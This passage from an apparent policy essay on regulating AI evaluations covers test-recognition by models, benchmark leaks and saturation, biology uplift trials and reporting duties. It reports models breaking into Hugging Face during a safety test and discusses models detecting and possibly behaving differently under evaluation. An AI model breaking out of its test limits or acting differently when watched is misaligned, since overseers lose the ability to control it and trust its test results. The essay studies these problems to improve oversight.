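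A model can also do harm before anyone has finished testing it. OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said on X that a badly behaved model could cause harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training. The EU Code and the state laws tie their main reports to a model's release, which is too late on this view.

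### Models can recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised EPA's laboratory test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road. In 2015, EPA warned manufacturers that it would also test cars outside the standard driving cycles. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that recognised the test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

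*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on whether they could tell the records of 413 tests from those of 333 real uses. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

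A model that can recognise a test when asked will not necessarily behave differently in one. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Still, the suspicion that a model has recognised a test can be enough to make the test useless. One outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

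A fixed public protocol is especially vulnerable to this problem because developers may train later models on its published text. Varied tests and checks on real use are harder for models to recognise, and both fit the open-method position.

A fixed method also caused problems in Li and colleagues' own work. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Some models scored up to 0.08 lower with that set than with questions chosen for them. Li and colleagues therefore fixed the procedure for choosing questions. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 on a fifth of the records, and kept the best combination. Two laboratories could follow that procedure even though different models would face different questions. An elicitation protocol could work the same way.

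### Publishing a test can spoil it

EPA publishes its fuel-economy test in full, and manufacturers can design cars for it. Publishing an AI benchmark carries a further risk, because a model can memorise the answers and people can look them up. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions from two public benchmarks. A few participants found the questions online, and the researchers stopped using one of the benchmarks early.

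Keeping a test secret is expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. He would have had to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. A responsible tester would then report them to the software's makers, who would fix them, so the next edition of the test would need new ones.

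Some biology tests have to stay secret anyway, since their questions could help an attacker.

All this counts against the fully public tests that Taylor calls for, but not against every fixed method. Examination boards publish the syllabus and the marking rules but keep the paper secret until the day of the exam. An AI law could similarly fix how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how testers score it, while an independent body wrote new questions each year. The public would have to trust that body to keep each year's questions equally difficult.

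### How long a test stays informative

A test is of little use for comparing models when they all score close to zero or close to 100%. Scores on two recent benchmarks rose very quickly from near zero towards 100%.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

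Suppose a law named one of these tests when the test launched, and the regulator reviewed the choice every three years. The table shows how much of the three years would pass before the best model reached the top of the scale.

| Test | Launch | Best score near 100% | Months | Share of a three-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, setup that preserves reasoning | March 2026 | September 2026 | 6 | 17% |
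| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 | 39% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | July 2027, if the recent pace continues | 16 | 44% |

The last row is an extrapolation. The standard score rose from 62.7% in early September to 70.3% in November, or about 3.8 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 29.7 points would take another eight months. Scores had risen faster before September, so the actual date could be earlier.

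The time it takes to write a standard adds to the problem, because a test can go out of date before the standard is published. On the drafting committee's 2025 forecast, most of the EU's delayed AI standards would take at least 39 months from the Commission's request in May 2023. A test picked at the start that lasted as long as FrontierMath Tier 4 would have been out of date for about two years when the standard appeared.

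These tests measure general ability, though, not danger. They are also among the tests on which models reached top scores fastest, and the FrontierMath scores come from different versions. A danger test doesn't need to rank the best models if officials only want to know which ones require safeguards. Once a model has passed the danger threshold, it requires safeguards however much higher its score rises, and officials can still use the test to clear weaker models from smaller developers.

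A test for dangerous capabilities can no longer reassure anyone about the leading models once they pass its threshold, which can be well below 100%. This has already happened in biology. According to METR, companies used to rule out some risks by pointing out that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but models now beat the experts on most of them. Testers need a harder test to find out whether such a model has reached a higher tier of danger.

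Supporters of settling the method first could reply that a three-year cycle isn't necessary, since a regulator could keep the procedure and replace the questions every six months. That would be a sensible compromise, but it would require a permanent staff of test writers, and most of the regulators in the earlier episodes took years to make a single revision.

### How far a test score is from a risk

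Even a current, well-run benchmark may not measure what officials care about. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. This result did not show whether a beginner using o3 could do the laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, the leading AI models as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

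Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the result surprised most of them. The respondents' median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, and the virologists' was 40%.

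Models of the same generation helped much more with work on a computer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions and design problems as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

The laboratory trial is also a non-detect, but its detection limit is known. So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The data are compatible with anything from a 76% fall in that rate to a 2.6-fold rise. Some results hinted at a benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55% of the others, and people with AI tended to get further through the tasks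 they did not finish.

The trial's results therefore make it unlikely that mid-2025 models have a very large effect on untrained novices. They cannot show that a model released in late 2026 is safe. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps experts, who can spot a model's mistakes.

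A later study of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), strengthened the warning. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials for the DNA task but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models probably explains some of the other failures, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

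Estimating outbreak risk from laboratory skill adds more uncertainty. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the study in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A hypothetical fivefold difference in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk, but these estimates are opinions, not measurements.

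This gap supports the method-first position's caution about early reports, since a law that required developers to report virology scores could alarm or reassure people for no good reason. Yet proper validation is slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new leading models while it ran, according to METR. The trial's organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what the quicker benchmarks mean. This would work only if a company could tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

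### What a law could fix without fixing the test

A law could leave the choice of test open and still settle how developers document it. Four requirements would address faults that have come up repeatedly:

- **Report contents.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria in six categories for reporting a chemical or biological evaluation, and sets no tasks.
- **Raw records.** Developers would keep a log of every run, including abandoned ones, for a regulator or auditor to inspect.
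- **Elicitation effort.** They would state the number of attempts, the tools, the time allowed and the version of the model.
- **Error estimates.** They would report how much the score varied between runs and how large an effect the test could have missed.

These requirements remain useful even when models reach 100% on a benchmark, and developers could meet them without publishing any test questions. The records also let others correct mistakes later. Rodriguez and colleagues could reinterpret the laboratory trial only because its organisers had kept the notebooks and the participants' conversations with the models.

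Error estimates are the most neglected of the four. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks. One, by Anthropic, had eight participants and reported no statistical method. Another reported a benefit of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, but gave only descriptive statistics, so a reader cannot tell whether the two models differed. A developer can easily admit such limits. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model gave novices more help in planning a biological weapon than an existing model did. The company acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

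But an error estimate covers only random variation. A developer could give its model one plain attempt at each of the forty practice networks, repeat the test ten times and report "6 break-ins, give or take 1". The narrow range would make a weak test look rigorous. Readers would need to check the elicitation details to see the problem, and most would not.

Keeping raw records also has risks. Logs of a biology test may contain dangerous answers, so developers would have to store them securely and show them only to cleared inspectors. Like a duty to report, a duty to keep records may lead companies to test less.

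Supporters of settling the method first would add that even good documentation doesn't let anyone rank two developers that ran different tests. ARC Prize's practice suggests a partial answer, because it publishes each model's score on a standard setup next to its score on the developer's preferred setup. A regulator could ask for both scores on a test of dangerous capabilities, using the first to compare models and the second to judge how much a model can do. It would first have to choose a common test, and replace it whenever it became too easy for the leading models.
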